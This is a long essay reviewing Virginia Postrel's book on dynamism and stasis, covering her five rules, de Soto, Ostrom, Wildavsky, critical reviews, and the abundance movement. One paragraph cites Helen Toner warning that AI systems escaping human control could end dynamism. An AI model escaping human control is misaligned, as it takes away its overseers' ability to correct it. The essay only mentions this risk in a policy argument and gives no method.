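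The example shows how a legislature can force discrimination on businesses that find it expensive. But freedom of contract also lets a business refuse a customer. Many Southern restaurants and hotels turned black customers away by choice as well as by law, and Congress had to override that choice in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A duty to serve all comers is also generic, since it ignores who the customer is, but it limits the owner's freedom to contract. Postrel's rule does not settle whether that duty or that freedom should take precedence.

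### Commitments that people can rely on

Few people will build a factory if a partner can take the machines. Postrel therefore wants contracts and property to be secure, so that people can undertake trials that take years and involve strangers. She takes her main evidence from *The Other Path* (1989), by the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto. His researchers found that anyone who obeyed every law needed 289 days, 11 permits and $1,231 to open a small garment factory in Peru. The cost was 32 times the monthly minimum living wage, not including sewing machines. Postrel also cites their finding that it took 83 months to get state-owned wasteland and permission to build modest homes on it.

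Many poor Peruvians did without the permits, illegally building almost half of Lima's housing and running nearly all its public transport. Requiring permits mostly violates the rule about acting on one's own knowledge. Working without them then caused trouble with commitments, because people outside the law could not use it to enforce a deal. De Soto imagines owning a button-making machine and agreeing to split the profits 60–40 with a friend who knows the buyers. Neither can hold the other to the bargain, so the friend goes into business with a relative who makes worse buttons.

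De Soto also argued that people without a secure title cannot mortgage their land to finance a business. Later research gives this only weak support. *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010), by Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky, compares squatter families near Buenos Aires who received titles with others who did not because the original owners of their plots were fighting the expropriation in court. The families with titles improved their houses and their children got more schooling, but they hardly borrowed more. In Peru, Erica Field and Maximo Torero found that a title helped people get loans for building materials from a state bank but made no difference to approval by private lenders. Besides a title, banks want a borrower to have a steady income and a house they can actually repossess.

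These results are consistent with much of Postrel's rule. She also says that people without titles will not invest in homes they might lose, and the Argentine families fit that well. Her claim that a secure house helps people start a business is weaker.

Governments can break commitments by refusing to recognise them, as American states then did with same-sex couples, or by rewriting them later. Postrel's example of rewriting is the federal ban on mandatory retirement, which left universities with tenured professors who never had to retire.

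### Criticism by expression and by example

People learn from trying things only if bad results come to light. Postrel distinguishes criticism by expression, such as a review that calls a product terrible, from criticism by example, such as selling a better one. She wants the law to protect both, and she wants anyone who runs an experiment to bear the effects if it fails.

Toyota's factories show criticism by example. In 1970 the company learned that Volkswagen could change the dies, the heavy tools that stamp out car parts, on a 1,000-ton press in two hours, while Toyota needed four. Toyota beat Volkswagen's time after six months of work and later cut the change to three minutes. American carmakers would have thought this impossible, but competition forced them to rethink their own production. Criticism by expression also helped spread the method, through the books and seminars that followed.

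Postrel credits free trade, but the car trade was not entirely free. Toyota had grown up behind Japanese barriers to foreign cars, and from 1981 Japan limited its car exports to the United States under American pressure. Detroit still learned a great deal from competition, but the case does not show that a company must face open competition from the start to learn.

Violence can also stop criticism. Postrel points out that terror was effective in the segregated South because the authorities did not control it, whereas Britain enforced the law against the machine-breaking Luddites. She also credits British police protection with allowing the novelist Salman Rushdie to stay alive and keep writing. A society that follows this rule therefore needs a fairly strong state, at least to protect people who anger their neighbours. But governments can silence critics more efficiently than any mob, which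 is why she distrusts laws that restrict speech or competition.

### Rules inside rules

Postrel told C-SPAN that the rule about nested frameworks was the hardest to explain, and she used McDonald's fries as an example. McDonald's wants its fries to taste the same everywhere, so it doesn't let franchisees experiment with them. A chef at another restaurant can cook a different dish every night, and customers can choose between the two. A rigid rule does little harm to learning if it covers one company and people can go elsewhere, but it becomes dangerous if it applies to everyone.

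Postrel explains the relation between general and specific rules with an idea from Stewart Brand's book *How Buildings Learn*. Brand divides a building into six layers: site, structure, skin, services, space plan and stuff. The site rarely changes, while people move their stuff, such as furniture, all the time. Slow layers constrain fast ones, and a good building keeps them separate enough that a plumber does not have to dig up the foundations. Postrel compares property, contract and free inquiry to the foundations, and matters such as library privileges to the furniture. Universities can then differ as much as fundamentalist Bob Jones and freewheeling Berkeley, and students and staff can choose the one they prefer.

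### The fishermen of Alanya

All five rules appear in a case that Postrel takes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage resources that many people use and nobody owns. Fishermen in Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, were fighting over the best places to set their nets. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* describes the system they worked out over about fifteen years. Every September they meet in a coffee house, list the named fishing sites, and draw lots. The sites are spaced so that nets do not interfere with each other. To stop anyone from keeping the best spot, every boat moves one site east each day until January, then one site west each day after the migrating fish turn round.

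The fishermen act on their own knowledge. Ostrom observed that officials could not have written such rules without paying staff to fish there for a long time. The units are generic, since a boat gets its turn no matter who owns it, but newcomers have to learn where the sites are from family and friends or by working as crew.

The commitments are less formal than Postrel's discussion of contract suggests. The fishermen deposit the signed agreement with the mayor and the local police, but it is not legally binding. A man who takes someone else's site will meet the person whose turn it is, and may face social pressure or even threats. At the yearly meeting, people can object and adjust the list, which grew from 34 sites in 1983 to 37 in 1985. The system operates under a national law that gives cooperatives some authority over local arrangements.

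Postrel writes that the system preserved both the peace and the fish stocks, but the evidence that it kept the peace is much stronger. Fishers use a rota to decide who fishes where, and a fixed list of sites limits how many nets are out at once but not the catch. The data in the SES Library are too limited to show how the fish or the system fared later.

Good general rules also don't guarantee good local ones. Two other fishing areas near Alanya failed to establish effective rules, as Ostrom reports in *Analyzing Institutional Failures and Fragilities*, a chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990). All three areas had the same national law, so that law cannot explain why only Alanya succeeded. Ostrom looked hard for specific rules that worked everywhere, found none, and settled for eight broad design principles. This supports Postrel's preference for general rules, but it also means that much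 depends on local people and luck.

### Neighbours, exits and the outermost layer

None of the five rules deals directly with harm to people who never agreed to an experiment. Epstein's list of simple rules, by contrast, includes protection against aggression, from which he derives the law on injuring others. Postrel could reply that a factory that poisons a river breaks her rule on feedback because it escapes the effects of its failure. That is a fair reading, but someone still has to measure the damage and decide who pays, and she does not say how.

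Habitat's players faced this problem. The designers gave them guns, and a "killed" avatar went home with empty pockets and its head in its hands. One player began shooting people at random to make a point. In a poll, half the players called killing a crime and half called it part of the fun. The designers then allowed guns and theft only outside the city limits, and the players later elected a sheriff, though the trial run ended before anyone decided what powers he should have. Splitting the territory was a good nested solution, but it would not work for smoke, which crosses city limits.

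Nested rules also depend on people being able to leave. A diner can easily stop going to McDonald's, but a franchisee may have put her savings into the restaurant. An Alanya fisherman who dislikes the lottery would have to give up a lifetime's knowledge of one stretch of coast to leave. Children do not choose the community that raises them. When leaving is this hard, people may stay under rules they dislike, so they also need a vote or a right of appeal.

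The outermost framework is the hardest to leave, and somebody has to write it. Morningstar and Farmer recommend giving users control of life inside the virtual world, but warn designers never to trust them with the underlying software. Players had altered their own copies of the program to cheat. The freedom in Habitat therefore depended on software that a few employees controlled completely. Internet protocols have a milder form of the problem. Engineers standardised a successor to the Internet Protocol in the 1990s because the old one had too few addresses. The old one is still widely used because nobody gains much by switching before everyone else does.

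Countries compete a little over basic rules. Postrel mentions Russian contracts payable in natural gas delivered in Germany, so that German law would apply. Most people cannot choose their legal system this way. The rules she most wants to keep stable therefore get the least trial and error, and she relies on philosophy, inherited law and history to get them right.

### Errors that cannot be undone

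Postrel's approach to danger in general draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who distinguished two strategies, anticipation and resilience. In *Risk and Safety*, he and Adam Wildavsky explain what each one requires. To anticipate a harm well, people must know what it will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse, and they seldom know all this. Resilience means learning from harm after it happens and recovering. It takes wealth, knowledge, communication and organisation, which also help against dangers that nobody foresaw. Societies that experiment a lot tend to accumulate more of these resources, so on this argument taking risks makes people safer in the long run.

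Postrel (1997) used the contrast in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* to explain why Silicon Valley coped with shocks better than technology companies in the East, and advised other places to "trust serendipity". Wildavsky had applied the idea to much more frightening risks. In his letter *Trial Without Error* (1979), he denied that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

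Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of a book by Wildavsky, attributes resilience to many people making small forays into the unknown and acknowledges that "some come to grief". The science-fiction writer David Brin, quoted by the economist Arnold Kling, pointed out that software makers in the East sold mainly to governments and banks. They had to find bugs before release, because no bank wants cash machines that give out money by mistake. Perhaps those companies planned ahead because they understood their customers, not because their culture was static.

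The strategy fails when there is only one trial and everyone is part of it. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. There was no second atmosphere without CFCs to compare with ours. The world did recover, as Wildavsky would have hoped, but through a treaty that phased out the chemicals for everyone, and the ozone layer is still healing. If the damage had been faster or permanent, wealth and knowledge would have come too late to help.

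In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, we would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky still held that resilience is usually better than anticipation, but agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Postrel adopted his contrast between anticipation and resilience, but her five rules include no such exception.

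Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who admires Postrel's book, writes in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) that catastrophic misuse of AI, or AI systems that escape human control, could be "game over for dynamism". She favours some precaution before companies release the most advanced models for anyone to download, as a narrow exception to the general value of openness. She warns that concentrating power to prevent catastrophe would also destroy the open future.

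A narrow exception seems right, but keeping it narrow is difficult. Almost every mistake does permanent harm to somebody, and so can delay, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug that regulators held up. The exception therefore has to cover only harms that are both very large and irreversible, and someone has to judge which harms qualify. If a board decides, opponents of all kinds of new technology will bring their fears to it, as they did to planning hearings. Leaving the decision to each experimenter would let the most optimistic one take the risk for everybody.

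## What reviewers said and how the argument has been used since

Newspapers mostly liked the book. James Glassman called it "brilliant" in The Washington Post and thought it explained why the economy had held up so well since the Cold War. Glassman was a friend of Postrel's and by February 1999 a trustee of the Reason Foundation, which publishes her old magazine, so his praise is weak evidence. John Tierney of The New York Times more usefully applied Postrel's categories to New York. He called Robert Moses, the official who drove expressways through the city's neighbourhoods, "the ultimate stasist technocrat", and described the preservation rules of the following era as a new form of stasism. Tierney's point was that Moses and the preservationists, whom New Yorkers usually think of as opposites, both wanted somebody in charge of what the city would look like.

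In November 1999 Vanity Fair reported that the book had "demi-cult status in the high-tech world", and counted Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, among Postrel's admirers. The remark appeared in a group profile of conservative women, a type of article that National Review (1999) complained glossy magazines kept running. The political magazines were more critical of the book, and several of the harshest reviews came from the right.

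### A silly question?

Kirkus Reviews (1998) gave the book a mixed review, calling it "provocative and pretentious" but saying that Postrel "is onto something" and welcoming her optimism as a relief from gloomier thinkers. The reviewer doubted that anyone could divide a complex world so neatly into dynamism and stasis, and complained that Postrel kept repeating how right she was without engaging the people who would challenge her. Her description of Clinton and Gingrich as mixtures of the two partly answers the first objection. The second is fair, since she labels Christopher Lasch, for example, without answering his arguments.

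David Gordon was much ruder in *Ask a Silly Question* (The Mises Review, 1999). He wrote that some changes are obviously good and others bad, so asking people whether they favour change as such is "a quintessential dumb question". He compared it to asking Postrel whether she favoured the One or the Many. But Postrel favours the freedom to try things and to criticise them, not every change. Her question is therefore who gets to decide, which isn't silly. Two people who both dislike a new superstore can disagree about whether the council should be able to stop it.

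Gordon made better arguments later in his review. He accepted Hayek's case against planners but denied that Popper's theory of knowledge added anything to it, because a central body could also sponsor bold experiments and test them severely. He is right that this is possible, and government research agencies do fund rival teams. But a founder whose idea fails runs out of money, while an agency can keep paying for a failed idea. That difference is about incentives, though, and Postrel can't derive it from Popper.

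Gordon also criticised Postrel's reply to people who like their neighbourhood as it is. She had written that if every voluntary experiment must leave everyone else's life alone, there can be no experiments. He called this a tautology, and said that people who want to keep their neighbourhood do not want the new one and that she had not shown why innovation should go as fast as possible. But Postrel only needs to show that giving every neighbour a veto harms other people too much, and California's house prices later supported that argument.

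### Libertarianism under another name

In Commentary in April 1999, Daniel Casse called the book "an attempt to repackage libertarianism" and said that its left-right coalitions were "temporary and tactical". The first charge was an obvious one because Postrel edited a libertarian magazine, but another conservative, the political scientist James Ceaser, had already given a good answer to it. In *Forward to the Future*, which first ran in The Weekly Standard in January 1999 and later appeared in the Washington Examiner, he wrote that libertarians treat individual liberty as the highest end, while for a dynamist it seems to be mainly a means, "vindicated by the progress it brings".

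If liberty matters because of what people learn by using it, a rule that helps everyone learn may be worth having even though it restricts somebody. A dynamist could support a law requiring manufacturers to report every case of cancer around a breast implant, while a strict libertarian would object to the compulsion. But the dynamist view also makes liberty less secure, because an official can always argue that restricting it in a particular case would bring more progress.

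Postrel has since moved towards Ceaser's reading. In 2007 she distinguished two intellectual traditions among American libertarians (*Post-Apocalyptic Libertarianism*, Cato Unbound). In one, which she associated with the novelist Ayn Rand and the economist Murray Rothbard, people want certainty and reason from first principles. The other runs from Hume and Smith to Hayek and Milton Friedman and "looks for understanding, for facts, and for solutions to specific problems". Gordon's publisher, the Mises Institute, works in Rothbard's tradition, which may explain some of his temper.

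In a January 2022 interview with Guy Denton for The Dispatch, *Does the Future Face New Enemies?*, Postrel said of the struggle over the word "libertarian", "We lost, they won the word." She now prefers to be called a classical liberal. She regretted not explaining the difference between dynamism and libertarianism at greater length. It was in the book, she said, "but people don't see it", and she pointed out that the book takes no general position on redistribution or intellectual property. Her blog post *Brink Lindsey on Liberal Fusionism* discusses a proposed alliance of liberals and libertarians. The first condition for the alliance, which she called the easiest part, is that both sides accept a safety net for the poor without pursuing equality for its own sake.

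Postrel gave her most compact definition of dynamism in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel* (Kabaservice, 2025), describing it as a liberalism that "centers learning as opposed to centering justice or centering freedom". She added that she had never thought of the state as the enemy, even at her most libertarian.

Casse still has a point about the book. Most of the people it criticizes are regulators or want more regulation, and most libertarians already accept the main jobs it gives the state, such as enforcing contracts and stopping violence. Someone who read only the 1998 text could understandably miss the distinction.

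### Metaphors, architects and sewers

In a June 1999 essay in The New Republic on the failures of American conservatism, the sociologist Alan Wolfe called the book "lively, engaging, and thought-provoking", but he thought its examples from nature and technology were "all metaphors" that did not amount to a political agenda. According to National Review's *Big, Bad Wolfe* (1999), Wolfe faulted conservatives for producing neither a great book to match John Rawls's nor a set of government programmes to put its ideas into practice. The columnist replied that this was like judging football by how many home runs the quarterbacks score.

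The joke also works as a defence of Postrel, who can hardly supply a plan for the future when she thinks nobody should have one. Her five rules are her agenda, and a legislator can at least learn from them what kind of law to avoid. Wolfe's word "metaphors" is harder to answer, because knowing that a forest keeps adapting won't help a senator decide whether to ratify a trade treaty.

Ceaser criticized the same weakness from the opposite direction. He read Postrel as finding one law of spontaneous growth everywhere, in ecosystems, languages and economies, and asked whether any free society had really been built on it. He noted that her book also includes mysterious "architects" who build the frameworks within which things grow, and that she does not like to say much about them. Mars Hill Audio's *The problem with dynamism without direction* opens with a passage from *Cyberselfish* (2000) by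 Paulina Borsook, a critic of Silicon Valley's politics. She lists some of what such people built: public spending on sanitation, education and waterways, and the legal changes that let women vote and own property.

Postrel's chapter on rules, with its stable foundations, is a better answer to Ceaser than to Borsook, because she says little about sewers. A dynamist can welcome a sewer, since people who don't catch cholera have more time to try things. But someone has to plan the pipes for the whole city at once, and the book gives no test for deciding what else needs to be planned that way.

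### Conservatives, play and the people who lose

Hillel Fradkin reviewed the book in The Public Interest in the winter of 2000 and took it more seriously than most reviewers did. He called it "the first political theory of the new dynamist world", but found its treatment of stasis "harshly polemical". He doubted that many people would describe their work as playful. He also thought Postrel "vastly overestimates the defects of the Right", because conservatives would defend the limited government that her vision needed.

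Postrel's main claim about work is narrower than the one Fradkin rejects, since play can be a source of new things even if most jobs are dull. Ceaser had a similar worry about where play belongs, and wrote that he could accept a playful soul at the head of Microsoft but not as commander-in-chief.

Fradkin's confidence in conservatives now looks misplaced. In *The Unplanned Path to Abundance*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Norberg (2025) lists what a Republican administration had done by that autumn. It had acquired a "golden share" in US Steel and a tenth of Intel, become the largest shareholder in the mining company MP Materials, and demanded 15 percent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from selling chips to China. President Trump compared the economy to a department store and said, "I own the store, and I set prices." When Kabaservice suggested to Postrel that the future's enemies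 were now in the White House, she answered, "Yes indeed, very much so."

In 2022 Postrel told The Dispatch that she worried more than she used to about the people displaced and communities broken by change, and was still trying to work out what to do about them. She still believed that an open society creates far more opportunities than it destroys. She sees families and communities as permanent human needs, but thinks nobody should try to preserve one particular form of them.

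Kabaservice raised a harder version of the worry with Postrel, citing the journalist Alan Ehrenhalt's view that most ordinary people do not enjoy a life of unrestricted choice. Postrel replied that people want both novelty and continuity. She gave the example of Maya women in Guatemala, who now mix styles from different villages and wear some machine-made clothes but have kept the look that matters to them.

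It is a nice example, but those women chose what to keep, which a weaver whose mill closes can't do. Postrel grew up among such mills in Greenville, South Carolina, which later attracted Michelin and BMW and now has a busy downtown, so she has seen a town recover. But the people who lost the old jobs may not have got the new ones. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that wages and employment in the American places most exposed to Chinese imports stayed depressed for at least a decade. Postrel may still be right about the overall gain, but it is not much use to a fifty-year-old man who can't sell his house.

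### What became of the 1990 forecast

In a 1990 essay for The Washington Post, Postrel named trade, immigration, urban growth and, above all, environmentalism as "the most contentious issues of the coming decade". They did become contentious, although trade and immigration did not dominate a presidential election until 2016. She also predicted that these issues would divide people over dynamism and stasis instead of by party, and that prediction has been much less accurate.

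Immigration did split the Republicans for a while. In 2013 the Senate passed a bill that offered many illegal immigrants a path to citizenship, with every Democrat and 14 Republicans in favour and 32 Republicans against. The Republican leaders of the House never held a vote on it, and under Trump most of the party came to support restriction. Postrel told Kabaservice that on the left, groups like the Sierra Club gradually purged opponents of immigration from their ranks. Casse's phrase "temporary and tactical" fits that coalition well.

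Postrel thinks George W. Bush and the Democrats would probably have agreed on an immigration reform if not for the attacks of September 11, 2001. She may be right, but California's voters had already passed Proposition 187 in 1994, with the backing of a Republican governor. The measure tried to deny public services to illegal immigrants.

The politics of trade have been stranger. Only 15 House Democrats voted for the Central American free-trade agreement in 2005, and it passed by two votes. President Trump later put tariffs on Chinese goods, and President Biden kept most of them and raised the duty on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent. When Trump extended tariffs to nearly every country in 2025, all the Senate's Democrats and four Republicans voted to end the emergency he had declared to justify them, and the measure passed 51 to 47. Senators who opposed these tariffs may not favor free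 trade in general, but if people's views of the future decided such votes, the results should depend less on who is president.

Industrial policy supports Postrel's argument better. Seventeen Republican senators voted in 2022 for the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and two years later Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, defended industrial policy "done right". The Niskanen Center's *The triumph of stasism* applies her terms more broadly and argues that populists on both sides distrust open-ended change and long for stability and control. Even this only partly matches her prediction. She expected stasists and dynamists to face each other, but it now looks more as if stasists are prospering in both parties while dynamists have no party of their own.

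One visible split within today's right is between technologists and "common good" conservatives. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses "American dynamism" to describe technology that serves national security, which Postrel says is different from what she means by dynamism. In *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, Farrell describes Vice President J. D. Vance telling a summit of that name that the two groups had no serious quarrel. Vance denied the tension so often that Farrell took the denials as evidence of it. Farrell also recalls that earlier conservative coalitions held together for decades despite similar strains.

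Ceaser predicted that in ten years the parties would not be divided between stasists and dynamists, that politics would still be about old questions of justice, and that America's trouble would come from "some hostile force on the international scene". The September 11 attacks came less than three years later. Postrel says her ideas went dormant once everybody started paying attention to foreign policy.

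### The abundance movement

Urban growth, the third item on her 1990 list, renewed interest in the book. The abundance movement wants to remove obstacles to building homes, energy projects and infrastructure. Its best-known text is *Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. In August 2026 Matthew Yglesias, another writer in the movement, called Postrel's book "extremely prescient on societal effects of rapid technological change". He credited her with seeing the conflict in 1998, when politics felt very different.

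Klein and Thompson wrote for fellow progressives, but their account of how building became so hard is close to Postrel's. She retells one of their examples in her review for Reason, *Lawn-Sign Liberalism vs. Supply-Side Progressivism*. In 1970 California passed a law that required environmental reports on substantial government projects. Two years later the state's Supreme Court applied it to a private developer's flats and shops because they needed a permit. The ruling benefited lawyers and consultants and hurt house buyers. Postrel told Kabaservice that the pro-housing campaign was the movement's most effective part but had not yet had big wins. The day before the interview came out, California exempted much new housing inside its cities from the 1970 law.

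Postrel disagrees with Klein and Thompson about what to build. She asks, "More what? Who decides and how?" They complain that California has failed to finish a high-speed railway while China has built 23,000 miles of track, but they never argue that California ought to have one. She points out that China has also built cities nobody wants to live in. She is also unimpressed by the Biden administration's promise of 500,000 charging stations for electric cars, of which seven were running by March 2024. She cites a Democratic pollster's finding that advertising the chargers pushed voters towards the Republicans. That shows only that the chargers were a poor campaign message, since drivers might still use them. Her observation that buyers were choosing hybrids is better evidence of what people want.

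Postrel would call Klein a technocrat, and he agrees. Before a panel in 2022, he brought up her book and told her, "I am a technocrat." Postrel has noticed that her 1990 essay, written before she added technocrats to her categories, would have put the abundance movement on the side of dynamism. The book's definitions instead put people who want the government to plan a million new homes in the same camp as people who want none built, which is a bad way to sort them for anyone who needs a home. She told Kabaservice that what matters is whom the technocrats choose as allies, and that in the late 1990s many of them had sided with dynamists in leaving the internet alone. That idea is more useful than the label, and her review ends by calling Klein and Thompson allies for now.

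Norberg is less patient. He cites the book to class both abundance progressives and national conservatives as planners, each with "a particular endgame in mind". His main example is Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that raised $15 billion, partly from taxpayers in four countries. It opened factories abroad and went into wood-based batteries, aviation and lithium refining before it could deliver car batteries on time, and it went bankrupt in March 2025. Norberg thinks the public money let it skip the small failures from which a company learns. That seems likely, but carmakers spending their own money also misjudged Northvolt and placed large orders with it.

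The most serious disagreement is about pollution. Klein and Thompson write that the market cannot by itself distinguish wealth that comes from burning coal from wealth created by better batteries, and that government can. Postrel's answer is a carbon tax, which adds the cost of the damage to the price of coal and leaves people free to find their own ways of using less. It is a good Hayekian answer, because a factory owner knows much more than an official about where the factory wastes fuel. But somebody still has to set the rate, and a tax on coal does not pay for early research into batteries when most of the benefit will go to people other than the inventor.
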